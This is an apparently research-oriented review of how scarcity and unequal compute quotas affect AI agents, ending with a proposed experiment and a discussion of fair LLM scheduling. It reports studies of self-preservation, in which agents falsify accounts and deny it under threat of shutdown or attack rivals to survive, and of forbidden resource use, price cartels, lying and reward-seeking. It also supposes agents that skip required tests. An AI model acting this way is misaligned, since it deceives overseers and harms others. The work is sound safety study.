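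Real animals often don't follow the rule. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* says that an extensive literature supports the rule only weakly. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, well-fed mice chose equally between a safe and a risky source of sugar water, but mice deprived of food or water avoided the risky one, the opposite of the prediction. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* found that rats avoided risk when food was easy to reach and were indifferent when it was far away. They shifted in the predicted direction but never came to prefer risk. The animals had to learn the odds by trial and error, so they may not have known them. An AI agent considering an untested shortcut rarely knows the odds either.

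### When stealing is the quickest way out

*Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* (De Courson and Nettle, 2021) applies the threshold to theft. In each round of its model, a simulated person works alone, cooperates with four others, or tries to steal what a cooperating group produces. Anyone below zero incurs a fixed penalty every round, no matter how far below they are. The table gives the default payoffs and their effect on someone who starts at −2, leaving out the model's random changes.

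| Action | Payoff | Resources afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work alone | 0 | −2 |
| Cooperate | +0.2, or −1 if somebody steals | −1.8 or −3 |
| Steal | +5 with probability 2/3, −10 with probability 1/3 | 3 or −12 |

Stealing gains nothing on average, but it is the only action that can lift this person above zero in one round. If the punishment doubles to 20, stealing loses on average but is still the best choice. The person already incurs the penalty for being below zero, so a larger punishment is a weak deterrent.

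De Courson and Nettle simulated populations of 500 in which everyone followed the best strategy for their situation. When average resources were 5.5 with a standard deviation of 3, nearly everyone ended up cooperating. With the same average but a standard deviation of 4, cooperation died out within a few rounds. If starting resources followed a normal distribution, about 3% of people began below zero in the more equal population and about 8% in the less equal one.

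The additional thieves did most of their damage by destroying trust. Cooperation is worthwhile only if a group escapes theft at least five times out of six, so better-off people started working alone. This creates no surplus, so nobody got richer and the poorest kept stealing.

Inequality matters in this model because it puts more people below the threshold. Raising everyone's resources would also help, unless the threshold rises too. When other agents get more computing time, the threshold rises for an AI agent racing them to a single prize, but not for one with a fixed task and deadline.

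In the model, when punishment was so light or so rare that theft brought a net gain on average, people with very few resources and people with plenty both stole, while those in the middle did not. The people with plenty could easily absorb the fine.

*Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani, Holton and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory on about 1,000 British and American adults who played online games for small sums. In the first of four studies, players started with 100 points and lost 50 pence for each round they spent below 100. An attempted theft was equally likely to gain 20 points or lose 40, so it lost 10 on average. The odds that a player would try to steal were 2.6 times as high below the threshold as above it (95% credible interval 1.4 to 5.0). Unlike the people in the model, the players seemed to respond to harsher punishment.

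### Taking chances and breaking rules

The threshold argument predicts that desperate agents will take risks, which need not involve breaking rules or harming anyone. People in De Courson and Nettle's model steal because theft offers the largest immediate payoff, and they would do just as well with an honest lottery that had the same odds and prizes. Radkani and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who couldn't safely reach a required total switched to riskier options that affected nobody else.

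A coding agent that is running out of tokens could try a faster method it hasn't used before, which is risky but breaks no rule. It could skip the required tests, which is risky and breaks a rule. It could also use another team's account key, which breaks a rule and takes resources from others but may carry little risk if nobody checks. Whether a shortage leads to harm therefore depends on what options the agent has and how much weight it gives to rules.

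To explain violence, *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* adds to the desperation threshold the assumption that violence gives people a reputation for toughness, which deters thieves. Software agents could benefit from such a reputation only if others recognized them from one encounter to the next.

### A forbidden source of power

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tests rule-breaking in a simulation called DECIDE-SIM. Four copies of a language model each start with a supply of power and lose one unit per turn for 13 turns. They can draw from a shared battery, give each other power, or tap a city grid that yields 10 units. Their instructions make survival the main goal but forbid tapping the grid because it supplies hospitals and homes. Tapping it always works, so the test measures obedience to the rule rather than willingness to take risks.

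An agent needs 12.5 units to last the whole game. In the scarce version, each agent starts with 10 and the shared battery holds another 10, so all four survive if each takes 2.5. In the other two versions, agents start with 15 or 30 units, which is more than they need. Eleven models each played every version ten times. The table shows the average number of times per game that the four agents together tapped the grid.

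| Model | Starting with 30 | Starting with 15 | Starting with 10 | Survival rate, starting with 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 93% |
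| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |

Five of the 11 models behaved significantly differently when the supply changed, although Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B went only from no violations to about one per game. The choice of model mattered much more than the supply. With 10 units each, the average ranged from 0.1 to 36 violations across models, while changing the supply shifted no model's average by more than about 12.

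Need doesn't explain the pattern well either. Averaged over all the models, violations rose from 11.2 per game to 13.4 and then 14.4 as the supply shrank. About two-thirds of that increase came when the supply fell from 30 units to 15, though agents had enough at both levels. In one game, a Gemini agent with 16 units called its supply "dangerously low" on turn 5, although it needed to use only about nine more. It may have reacted to the falling number without working out how much it needed.

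The two models that almost never used the grid didn't manage the shortage well. By the paper's figures, their agents drew all 10 units from the battery, but fewer than half survived. This is roughly what would happen if two agents each took the maximum of five units and left nothing for the others. Agents of every model rarely gave power away. A group can therefore obey the rule about outsiders and still let some of its members monopolize its supply.

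Changes in wording reduced violations more than changes in supply. Mohammadi and Yavari added three sentences telling agents that they felt guilt after tapping the grid and satisfaction after sharing power. In the scarce version, this reduced violations by Gemini 2.0 Flash from 36.0 to 8.5, with no loss of survival, while tripling its starting supply reduced them only to 24.7. The same sentences had less effect on Qwen 2.5 72B, whose violations fell from 31.3 to 20.8. A system that reported feelings of guilt only after each violation worked better for Qwen, reducing its violations to 6.9. Some agents that knew about the guilt in advance planned to break the rule first and make amends later.

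### The threat of replacement

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a language model manage a simulated company's accounts for five years and told it that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal. They also made it aware that its work might not be fully monitored. They ran each of four models five times. All 20 runs produced accurate reports in the two profitable years. In the three loss-making years that followed, 7, then 10, then 14 runs reported a false profit. In many of these, the agent also overwrote the original data, and three of the four models denied it even when the researchers showed them the evidence.

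These results are worrying for anyone who wants to put an agent in charge of accounts, but they show little about scarcity because the agent had all the tokens and tools it needed. The comparison between profitable and unprofitable years also doesn't separate fear of dismissal from a general tendency to report good news.

Lu and colleagues then built SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 written dilemmas. Each offers an AI system a safe choice that may lead to its shutdown and a risky one that protects it. In one, a hospital's AI system could secretly alter the test results of a more efficient rival. The researchers asked each model to write a "superficial thought" to show users and an "inner thought" that nobody else would see, and to make a choice in each.

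| Model | Risky choice shown to users | Risky choice in the "inner thought" | Refused to choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 45.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |

The large gap for GPT-5-Chat could come from role-play rather than hidden dangerous intentions, because asking a model for a public thought and a secret one strongly encourages a story about a deceitful machine. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show the "inner thoughts" are the models' real ones. Their follow-up supports the role-play explanation. When they asked for just one choice, Llama 3.1 8B took the risky option in 4.1% of cases instead of 45.9%, and Qwen3-8B in 8.2% instead of 25.8%.

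The follow-up also found that pressure to finish a task can affect an agent's behavior. Adding a few sentences about the importance of the mission, and about becoming useless after shutdown, raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 8.2% to 46.4%. The rates of the other two models tested rose by at most about 8 percentage points. A principal who tells an agent to finish no matter what may therefore make it more dangerous without changing its budget.

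### Two agents with no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a simulated grid where agents harvest sugar. Their agents spend energy whether they move or stay put, and die when it runs out. They can share energy, or kill a neighbour and take what it has. The instructions explain these rules but don't tell the agents to survive.

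In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials. In many trials, the pair searched for food together until both starved.

Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence to the instructions, "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. They interpret the drop as evidence that GPT-4o's earlier aggression reflected a real survival instinct. It could equally mean that the model follows whatever story its instructions suggest. The evidence is thin, because the percentages suggest only about six trials per model and version. With six trials each, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would occur by chance about 8%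 of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami don't report a version of the two-agent test with plenty of food, so we can't tell how much of the aggression was due to scarcity. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked other agents in a larger world that did have food.

A different test in the same paper found that danger can make agents more cautious. The researchers told an agent to fetch treasure beyond a poison zone that would kill it. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always headed for the treasure when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when poison was in the way. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time, even with the poison. An agent that quietly gives up may be a more common problem for its principal than one that attacks its neighbours.

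### Paying for every token

The simulation closest to the situation of a real AI agent is the one that Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Energy Society*, because its agents pay for their own thinking. Five agents run on small open models for 30 rounds. Each call to a model costs energy according to the number of tokens *T* it generates and the model's size *S* in billions of parameters:

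$$C = 0.015 \times T \times \sqrt{S}$$

A model of size 4 uses 30 units of energy per thousand tokens, and one of size 9 uses 45. Agents earn 200, 500 or 800 units by answering easy, medium or hard exam questions, and agents that correctly answer the same question share the reward. Agents can also donate energy or sit out a round. An agent with no energy left stops until another agent gives it some.

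The researchers ran the game with the goal of maximizing either the agent's own energy or the group's. They also ran a version with half as many jobs. The table shows the average number of rounds each agent stayed active over five runs.

| Model | Own energy, 12 jobs | Own energy, 6 jobs | Group's energy, 12 jobs | Group's energy, 6 jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
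| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 9.2 | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 9.8 |

The two larger models were at a disadvantage here because they used more energy per token and also wrote more, so they used energy faster than they earned it. When agents pursued only their own energy, no agent in the 12-job version donated anything. With the shared goal, 29% of Gemma's actions were donations, and almost all donations in the group went to the two larger models. This kept the larger models running longer, but Gemma ran out of energy in two of the five runs.

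The donations probably worked against their intended goal. The two larger models earned only 0.45 and 0.36 units for each unit they spent, so reviving them tended to reduce the group's total. When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra charge for model size, no agent ran out of energy and the donations stopped. The agents seem to have donated to rescue others rather than to even out their holdings.

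Agents didn't act desperately when the number of jobs was halved. Attempting hard questions is the natural way to gamble in this game, and the share of attempts that went to them fell from 38% to 33% among agents working for themselves and rose from 36% to 39% among those with the shared goal. Agents also used about 17 fewer units of energy per round, partly because they used fewer tokens to decide what to do. They may have been trying to save energy, but a shorter list of jobs also takes less thought.

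Agents running low on energy sometimes waited. With 12 jobs and no shared goal, the two larger models waited on 10% and 14% of their turns, compared with at most 1% for the others. Waiting doesn't restore energy in this world, so it only delayed running out. A deployed agent whose rate limit refills every minute would gain much more from waiting.

In another version, also with 12 jobs, agents could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B, one of the two disadvantaged agents, did so. It did this four times, always when agents had selfish goals, which is too few to show a pattern. Agents with selfish goals did use advice more slyly, by recommending the same job to several others, who would then have to split the reward.

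### Shortage without the threat of death

DECIDE-SIM and the Energy Society come closest to varying scarcity alone. The three versions of DECIDE-SIM differ only in their starting supplies, although the program also adds a crisis warning when an agent's power falls below 5 units. The scarce version of the Energy Society differs from the original only in the number of jobs. In DECIDE-SIM, scarcity increased rule-breaking by some models and changed it little in most others. In the Energy Society, its effects were small and mixed. Both are simulations that use weaker models than today's best agents do.

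Running out of power in these games is fatal or nearly so, but an AI agent that reaches a rate limit can usually continue a minute later. It faces a threshold like the one in the opening example only if its deadline comes before the allowance refills or its budget is too small for the task. Even then, it can often switch to a cheaper model, trim its context, ask its principal for more, or report that it can't finish. Agents in the three simulated worlds couldn't give the most obvious honest response to a shortage, which is to ask a person for more.

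None of these experiments placed identical agents in one group and gave some fewer resources than others. All four agents in DECIDE-SIM start equal, and the rich and poor agents in the Energy Society run on different models. Johnson varied the scarcity ratio but gave every agent the same access, and SovSim's subordinate agents had less power than their king but drew on the same pool. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving half the agents in a group a small token budget, keeping the model and instructions the same, including a way to ask for more, and recording which agents break a rule.

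### Whether a desperate agent catches up

Risk-taking by poor agents could narrow the gap between rich and poor or preserve it. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* describes both possibilities in animals. Hungry animals usually have reason to forage more boldly than well-fed ones, so they gain more food and the difference disappears. But in a model of two animals that benefit from foraging together, the hungrier one keeps leaving shelter first and returning last, yet can remain in worse condition for some time.

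Punishment can also keep a poor agent poor. In De Courson and Nettle's model, someone with resources of −1 who is caught stealing loses 10 and drops to −11. If random changes are left out, that person then needs three successful thefts in a row to get back above zero, and the chance of that is 30%. If the punishment is 20, the person needs five in a row, and the chance falls to 13%. The harsher penalty can therefore leave people with no better option than to keep stealing.

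An agent that breaks a provider's rules when it runs short could also leave its principal with fewer resources. Anthropic assigns tiers partly on an account's standing, so a violation might lower the limits for every later agent that uses the account.

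## Whether unequal access teaches agents different habits

An agent that skips a required test because it is short of tokens may run the test the next day, after its allowance refills. In that case, it was only reacting to the shortage. If it keeps skipping the test when it has plenty of tokens, it has learned a habit. An observer can tell the two cases apart only when the agent's access changes.

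The experiments described so far mostly measure how agents react to scarcity and power. A game of DECIDE-SIM or SovSim lasts 12 or 13 turns, which leaves little time to form a habit. In the threshold example, the agent that gambles and the agent that plays safe would swap strategies if they swapped computing time.

Unequal access would cause lasting differences in character only if disadvantaged agents form habits, because they may then keep taking shortcuts after moving to a better account. If they are only reacting to scarcity, their principals can end the bad behaviour by buying more tokens.

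### Four ways a deployed agent could learn

A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its replies, normally stay fixed while an agent uses it. Any lesson therefore has to be stored elsewhere, such as in the agent's notes, its instructions or the next version of the model. Claims about what unequal quotas would teach through each of these routes rest mostly on argument.

Many agents keep notes for later sessions. An agent with a low rate limit might write that running every test uses up its hourly allowance and that running a few is enough. An agent with a high limit would have no reason to write this. Copies of a model that read the same note would all learn to run fewer tests, while copies working for different accounts would develop different habits.

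Habits learned under a low limit should last longer than habits learned under a high one. An agent that moves from a high limit to a low one soon has requests refused and has to adjust. An agent that moves from a low limit to a high one gets no error message for using too little, so it won't discover that it can use more as long as it follows its note from when the limit was low. Its principal can read the note and delete it, though.

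*Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) shows how stored experience can make similar agents differ. Its agents keep running values for trust and caution. After 12 events in one environment, trust had risen by 0.35 and caution had fallen by 0.20. In another environment, trust fell by 0.34 and caution rose by 0.37. In two other versions of the agent, the values didn't change. The designers built in the link between events and values, so the result doesn't show that agents would develop such differences on their own. The events also had nothing to do with quotas.

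Principals also learn, and they pass on their lessons by revising their agents' instructions. A freelancer who gets an alarming bill might tell the agent to check its work less, while a firm with reserved capacity might ask for every result to be checked twice. Every agent in a fleet would follow the new instruction, so the fleets would behave differently even if they used the same model. Small changes in wording can matter a lot. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a few sentences of pressure to finish had a large effect on one model. An instruction written during a shortage could stay in place for months because nobody rereads it.

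A developer can also train a new version of the model on records of earlier work. Successful attempts under a tight quota are more likely to include shortcuts, so training on them would teach shortcuts. But if a provider pools all its customers' records, every copy of the new model learns the same habits, whoever pays for it. Pooled training could therefore make agents worse without making them differ by rank. Training would make them differ only if somebody trained separate versions, for example if a firm adapted a model using only its own records.

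Removing records of obvious rule-breaking from training data may not stop a model from learning to break rules. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines a version of Google's Gemini that was confused about dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. It traces both behaviours largely to the "teacher" model that wrote the training examples. For certain small sets of prompts, the behaviours disappeared when a different teacher wrote the answers, but not when the prompts were dropped. Records from agents that had learned to cut corners might similarly pass on the habit, even if no single record showed it.

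Separately trained copies can also diverge by chance. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained one small model 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, and had it score its own answers. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, and one regularly stated that its draft deserved full marks. This was a toy project, and a model that chooses its own reward can drift more than one with a fixed test. Still, if two separately trained agents behave differently, that is only weak evidence that their quotas caused the difference.

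The fourth route is replacement, which can change a population even if no individual agent learns anything. A principal who ranks agents by completed work will tend to retire those with small quotas, largely regardless of how they behave. But among agents with equally small quotas, those that skip checks will finish more work and survive. If the principal then replaces the retired agents with copies of the survivors, including their notes and instructions, the shortcut spreads through the fleet. Selection for the shortcut would be weaker in a fleet with generous quotas.

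### Learned aggression in a game with few apples

In an older simulation, learning programs acquired something like a habit of aggression. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of small neural networks on an apple game much like Perolat and colleagues'. Each apple grew back after a set time, and a player could remove its rival for a while by hitting it twice with a beam. Firing had no benefit except to give the player sole access to the apples while the rival was gone.

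The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a removed rival stayed away. After 40 million steps of training, players fired more where apples were scarce or removals were long. The differences appeared early and mostly persisted. When further training changed how often a player fired, the rate almost always rose.

This alone could be a reaction to scarcity. But Leibo and colleagues also matched players trained with plentiful apples and short removals against players trained with scarce apples and long removals. The scores formed a prisoner's dilemma. An aggressive player did better than a peaceful one against either kind of opponent, yet two peaceful players did better than two aggressive ones. The two kinds of player got different results in the same game, so they must have kept behaving differently, which is a learned habit in the sense used here.

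The players differed in two ways, so scarcity may not have been the whole cause. Each match was a single game of 1,000 steps, too short to show whether an aggressive player would become less aggressive after a longer period of plenty. Both players in a training game had faced the same scarcity, so the experiment tests what agents learn from shortage but not what they learn from having less than their rivals.

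What agents learn also depends on the task. In a second game, about hunting in packs, the scores again formed a prisoner's dilemma, but a change that encouraged cooperation in one game discouraged it in the other.

### Lies and cartels in a vending business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which an agent manages a vending machine for a year and tries to make as much money as it can. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email each other. A reference page titled *Andon Labs* quotes the Arena instructions given to Claude Mythos Preview, including a threat to shut down underperforming agents.

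Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs found no such lying or use of supplies by Opus 4.8, which still fixed prices, but less often. In one case it agreed on prices with its rivals and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened agents with a price war if they broke such agreements.

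Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8.

This is the most direct evidence here that training for competition can give a language model bad habits. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 behaved differently in the same simulation, so the difference came from the models, not their situation. Every copy of Opus 4.7 would have had the same training, whatever its principal's budget.

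The comparison isn't controlled, because the two models differ in other ways too. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also lied, but Anthropic's explanation covers only Opus 4.7.

Opus 4.8 also did worse at business, sending about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 and paying suppliers about twice as much. Anthropic connects this with the missing training and says it is trying to teach business skills without the dishonesty. A customer choosing an agent by profit alone would have picked Opus 4.7, so customers' choices could favour habits that the developer is trying to remove.

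Some of the losses may instead have come from the reasoning setting. At "Max", Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens as at the lower "High" setting and had to condense its memory more than twice as often. It did much better at "High", though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning made Opus 4.8 forget more. If so, an agent with a larger token budget may learn less from its own experience.

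When Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, it seemed worried about punishment, so some of its better conduct may have been a reaction to the risk of getting caught. In one case, it turned down a price agreement because it was "risky and probably against the rules". In another, it noted that agents could report each other for unfair behaviour, decided that coordinating prices was not clearly forbidden, and went ahead.

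The improvement didn't carry over to Anthropic's next models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 inventing a cheaper quote to pressure a supplier and planning to make a competitor depend on it for stock. Fable 5 also started price collusion in an Arena match where its competitors, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, did not. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

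Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, models from three companies, also coordinated their prices in a later test. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. These tests compare different models, so they don't show what one model would learn from a larger or smaller quota.

### How training could turn scarcity into a habit

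In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want or to work out what the grader rewards. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI call the second tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

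Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. They did this with models from an early and a late stage of training OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

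| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so the large change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty. More training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed would score well, rather than simply making it more dishonest.

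If agents with small quotas come to believe that only finished tasks count, a reward-seeking model might break more promises in a low tier than in a high one, even though all its copies have the same weights. The copies in the low tier would be reacting to their situation, but training would have strengthened that reaction. They would stop if their beliefs about the grader changed, but giving them more tokens might not change those beliefs.

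The experiment included no quotas or rivals, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The effect may also depend on the model, since vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find it.

Other researchers are trying to measure how training makes a trait more or less common. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for the pressures involved, called trait selection decomposition. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the average level of a trait *s* when attempts multiply in proportion to their success *w*:

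$$\Delta\bar{s} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}$$

Suppose an agent skips the required tests in half of its attempts. Under a tight quota, it finishes in time in 80% of the attempts that skip the tests and 40% of those that run them. The covariance between skipping the tests and succeeding is 0.1 and average success is 0.6, so the share of attempts that skip the tests rises by about 17 percentage points in one round, from 50% to 67%. Under a generous quota, the agent finishes 90% of the time whether or not it skips the tests, so the covariance is zero and the share stays at 50%. The grader is the same in both cases, but the quota changes which attempts succeed.

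A trait that doesn't help can still spread if it tends to accompany one that does. Suppose 80% of the attempts that skip the tests also omit a report to the user, while only 20% of the others do. Omitting the report has no effect on success, but as skipping the tests becomes more common, the share of attempts that omit the report rises from 50% to 60%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows this pattern in a small simulated system, where traits that correlated with reward became more common and traits that correlated negatively became rarer. Scarcity could therefore spread habits that nobody meant to reward.

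These equations describe how a habit would spread if scarcity made it earn more reward. They don't show whether scarcity has that effect when real agents are trained, and skipping the tests would have no advantage if the grader checked for them. Training under many different quotas might also teach something more general than thrift. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, so an agent trained under many quotas might learn to look for whatever scores well under its current one.

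### Why the records of real agents could mislead

Comparing the records of well-funded and poorly funded agents can mislead, because better-funded agents often run on better models. Suppose quotas have no effect on behaviour, and one model breaks a rule in 2% of tasks while a cheaper one does so in 10%. If 80% of well-funded agents and 20% of poorly funded ones use the first model, and the rest use the cheaper one, the well-funded group will break rules in 3.6% of tasks and the poorly funded group in 8.4%. A researcher might wrongly conclude that low quotas had taught the second group to misbehave.

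The bias could also go the other way, since a newer model isn't always more honest, as Fable 5 showed.

The two groups are also likely to have different principals watching them. If a firm's reviewers catch every violation by its agents, while freelancers notice only one in ten, the recorded rates in the example become 3.6% and 0.84%, so the well-funded agents now look worse. Close monitoring may also change the agents' behavior if they worry about punishment, as Opus 4.8 seemed to.

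Agents face different temptations depending on their tasks. A large company's agent that negotiates with suppliers all day has far more occasions to lie about a rival offer than a student's agent that only fixes bugs in a homework assignment.

Cause and effect could even run backwards, if an account has a low limit because its agents broke the provider's rules earlier.

### Swapping the quotas

Random assignment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could take copies of one agent with the same model, tools, instructions and tasks, and randomly give half of them a high quota and the rest a low one. Each copy would keep its own notes for a few weeks. The researchers would then swap the quotas of half the copies in each group and record what happened. Finally, they would test all the copies under the same quota, with their notes intact.

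The table uses invented rates of rule-breaking to show what each explanation predicts just after the swap. The predictions differ for the copies whose quotas changed.

| Quota while learning | Quota after the swap | If agents only react | If agents have learned habits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | 2% | 2% |
| High | Low | 10% | 2% |
| Low | High | 2% | 10% |
| Low | Low | 10% | 10% |

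In the final test, agents that only react to current conditions would all behave alike, whatever their history. If agents that learned under a low quota still broke more rules, that would suggest they had formed a habit during the shortage. The period after the swap would show how quickly habits fade. If thrifty habits do last longer than extravagant ones, copies that moved from a low quota to a high one should change more slowly than those that moved the other way.

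All copies would need a way to ask for more tokens, and the researchers would have to check every copy equally closely, preferably without knowing its group. They could also erase some copies' notes before the final test. If the difference between the groups vanished in those copies, the habit was stored in the notes. The same design would work for further training if each copy were trained separately, though this would cost much more.

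The experiment would also need many copies. If rates of rule-breaking vary between copies by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, it would need about 63 copies per group, or about 250 across all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. Running more tasks on a few copies wouldn't replace additional copies, because all of a copy's tasks share one learning history. Zhong's 60 models were very different, which suggests that the variation could be large when each copy has its own training.

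Of the studies described here, Leibo and colleagues' matches are the closest to the swap experiment, but they compared players trained in different worlds rather than agents with different ranks in the same world. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models write strategies for the same apple game. A first version of the swap experiment could use that game and assign each model a random limit on the tokens it may use to revise its strategy.

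## Allocation rules that narrow or widen the gap

Many model servers handle requests in order of arrival, so a customer that sends more requests gets more of the server. A rate limit restrains such a customer, but it can leave machines idle when few others need them. Computer scientists and economists have designed more careful rules for sharing capacity, each of which equalises one thing, such as tokens, delay or the price per unit, and leaves others unequal.

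### Equal shares for busy customers

Under max-min fairness, the server raises every customer's share at the same rate. Once a customer has all it wants, its share stops growing, and the others keep dividing what is left. If three customers want 10, 30 and 100 units from a server that can supply 90, they get 10, 30 and 50. The third customer can't reduce the other two shares by asking for more.

*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to model servers with a scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter. The scheduler keeps a count for each customer and starts the oldest waiting request of the customer with the lowest count. It adds one point for each input token when a request starts and two for each output token as the model generates it, because output takes more resources to produce. Suppose customer A's count is 5,000 and customer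 B's is 3,000. B goes first, and if its request has 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, B's count also reaches 5,000.

A customer that has been away would otherwise return with a very low count and could push ahead of everyone for some time. The scheduler therefore raises a returning customer's count to the lowest count among those already waiting, so customers can't save up unused capacity.

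If two customers both have requests waiting throughout some period, the service they receive in that period can differ by at most

$$2\max(w_{\text{in}}L,\; w_{\text{out}}M)$$

where $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ are the points per input and output token, *L* is the longest input and *M* is the number of tokens the server can hold at once. In the main tests *M* was 10,000, so the limit was 40,000 points, whether the customers were busy for a minute or a month.

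Sheng and colleagues replayed traffic from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, on a real server. They treated each of the site's 27 models as a customer. The last column gives the average gap in service between customers, so a lower number means more equal service.

| Rule | Tokens per second | Gap in service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First come, first served | 777 | 434 |
| Virtual Token Counter | 779 | 252 |
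| At most 30 requests a minute each | 747 | 309 |
| At most 20 requests a minute each | 694 | 196 |
| At most 5 requests a minute each | 340 | 84 |

The strictest rate limit produced the most equal service, but it did so by refusing so many requests that the server's output fell by more than half. The Virtual Token Counter narrowed the gap by about 40% without reducing output.

The same scheduler can also widen the gap, because it divides service according to weights the operator chooses. If the operator gives one customer a weight of ten and another a weight of one, the first gets ten times as much service when both are busy.

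Giving agents equal numbers of tokens is also imperfect, because the same number of tokens can use very different amounts of hardware, as *Equinox* (2025) points out. In *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) lengthened the contexts on a server from about 4,000 tokens to 123,000. The time to produce each new token roughly tripled for two of the models and hardly rose for a third. On the two models that slowed down, an agent with a long context gets more of the machine than its token count suggests.

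### Schedulers for whole tasks

Equal sharing at every moment can be needlessly slow. Suppose two tasks would each take 10 minutes alone. If they share the server equally, both finish after 20 minutes. If the server runs one first and then the other, the first finishes after 10 minutes and the second still finishes after 20.

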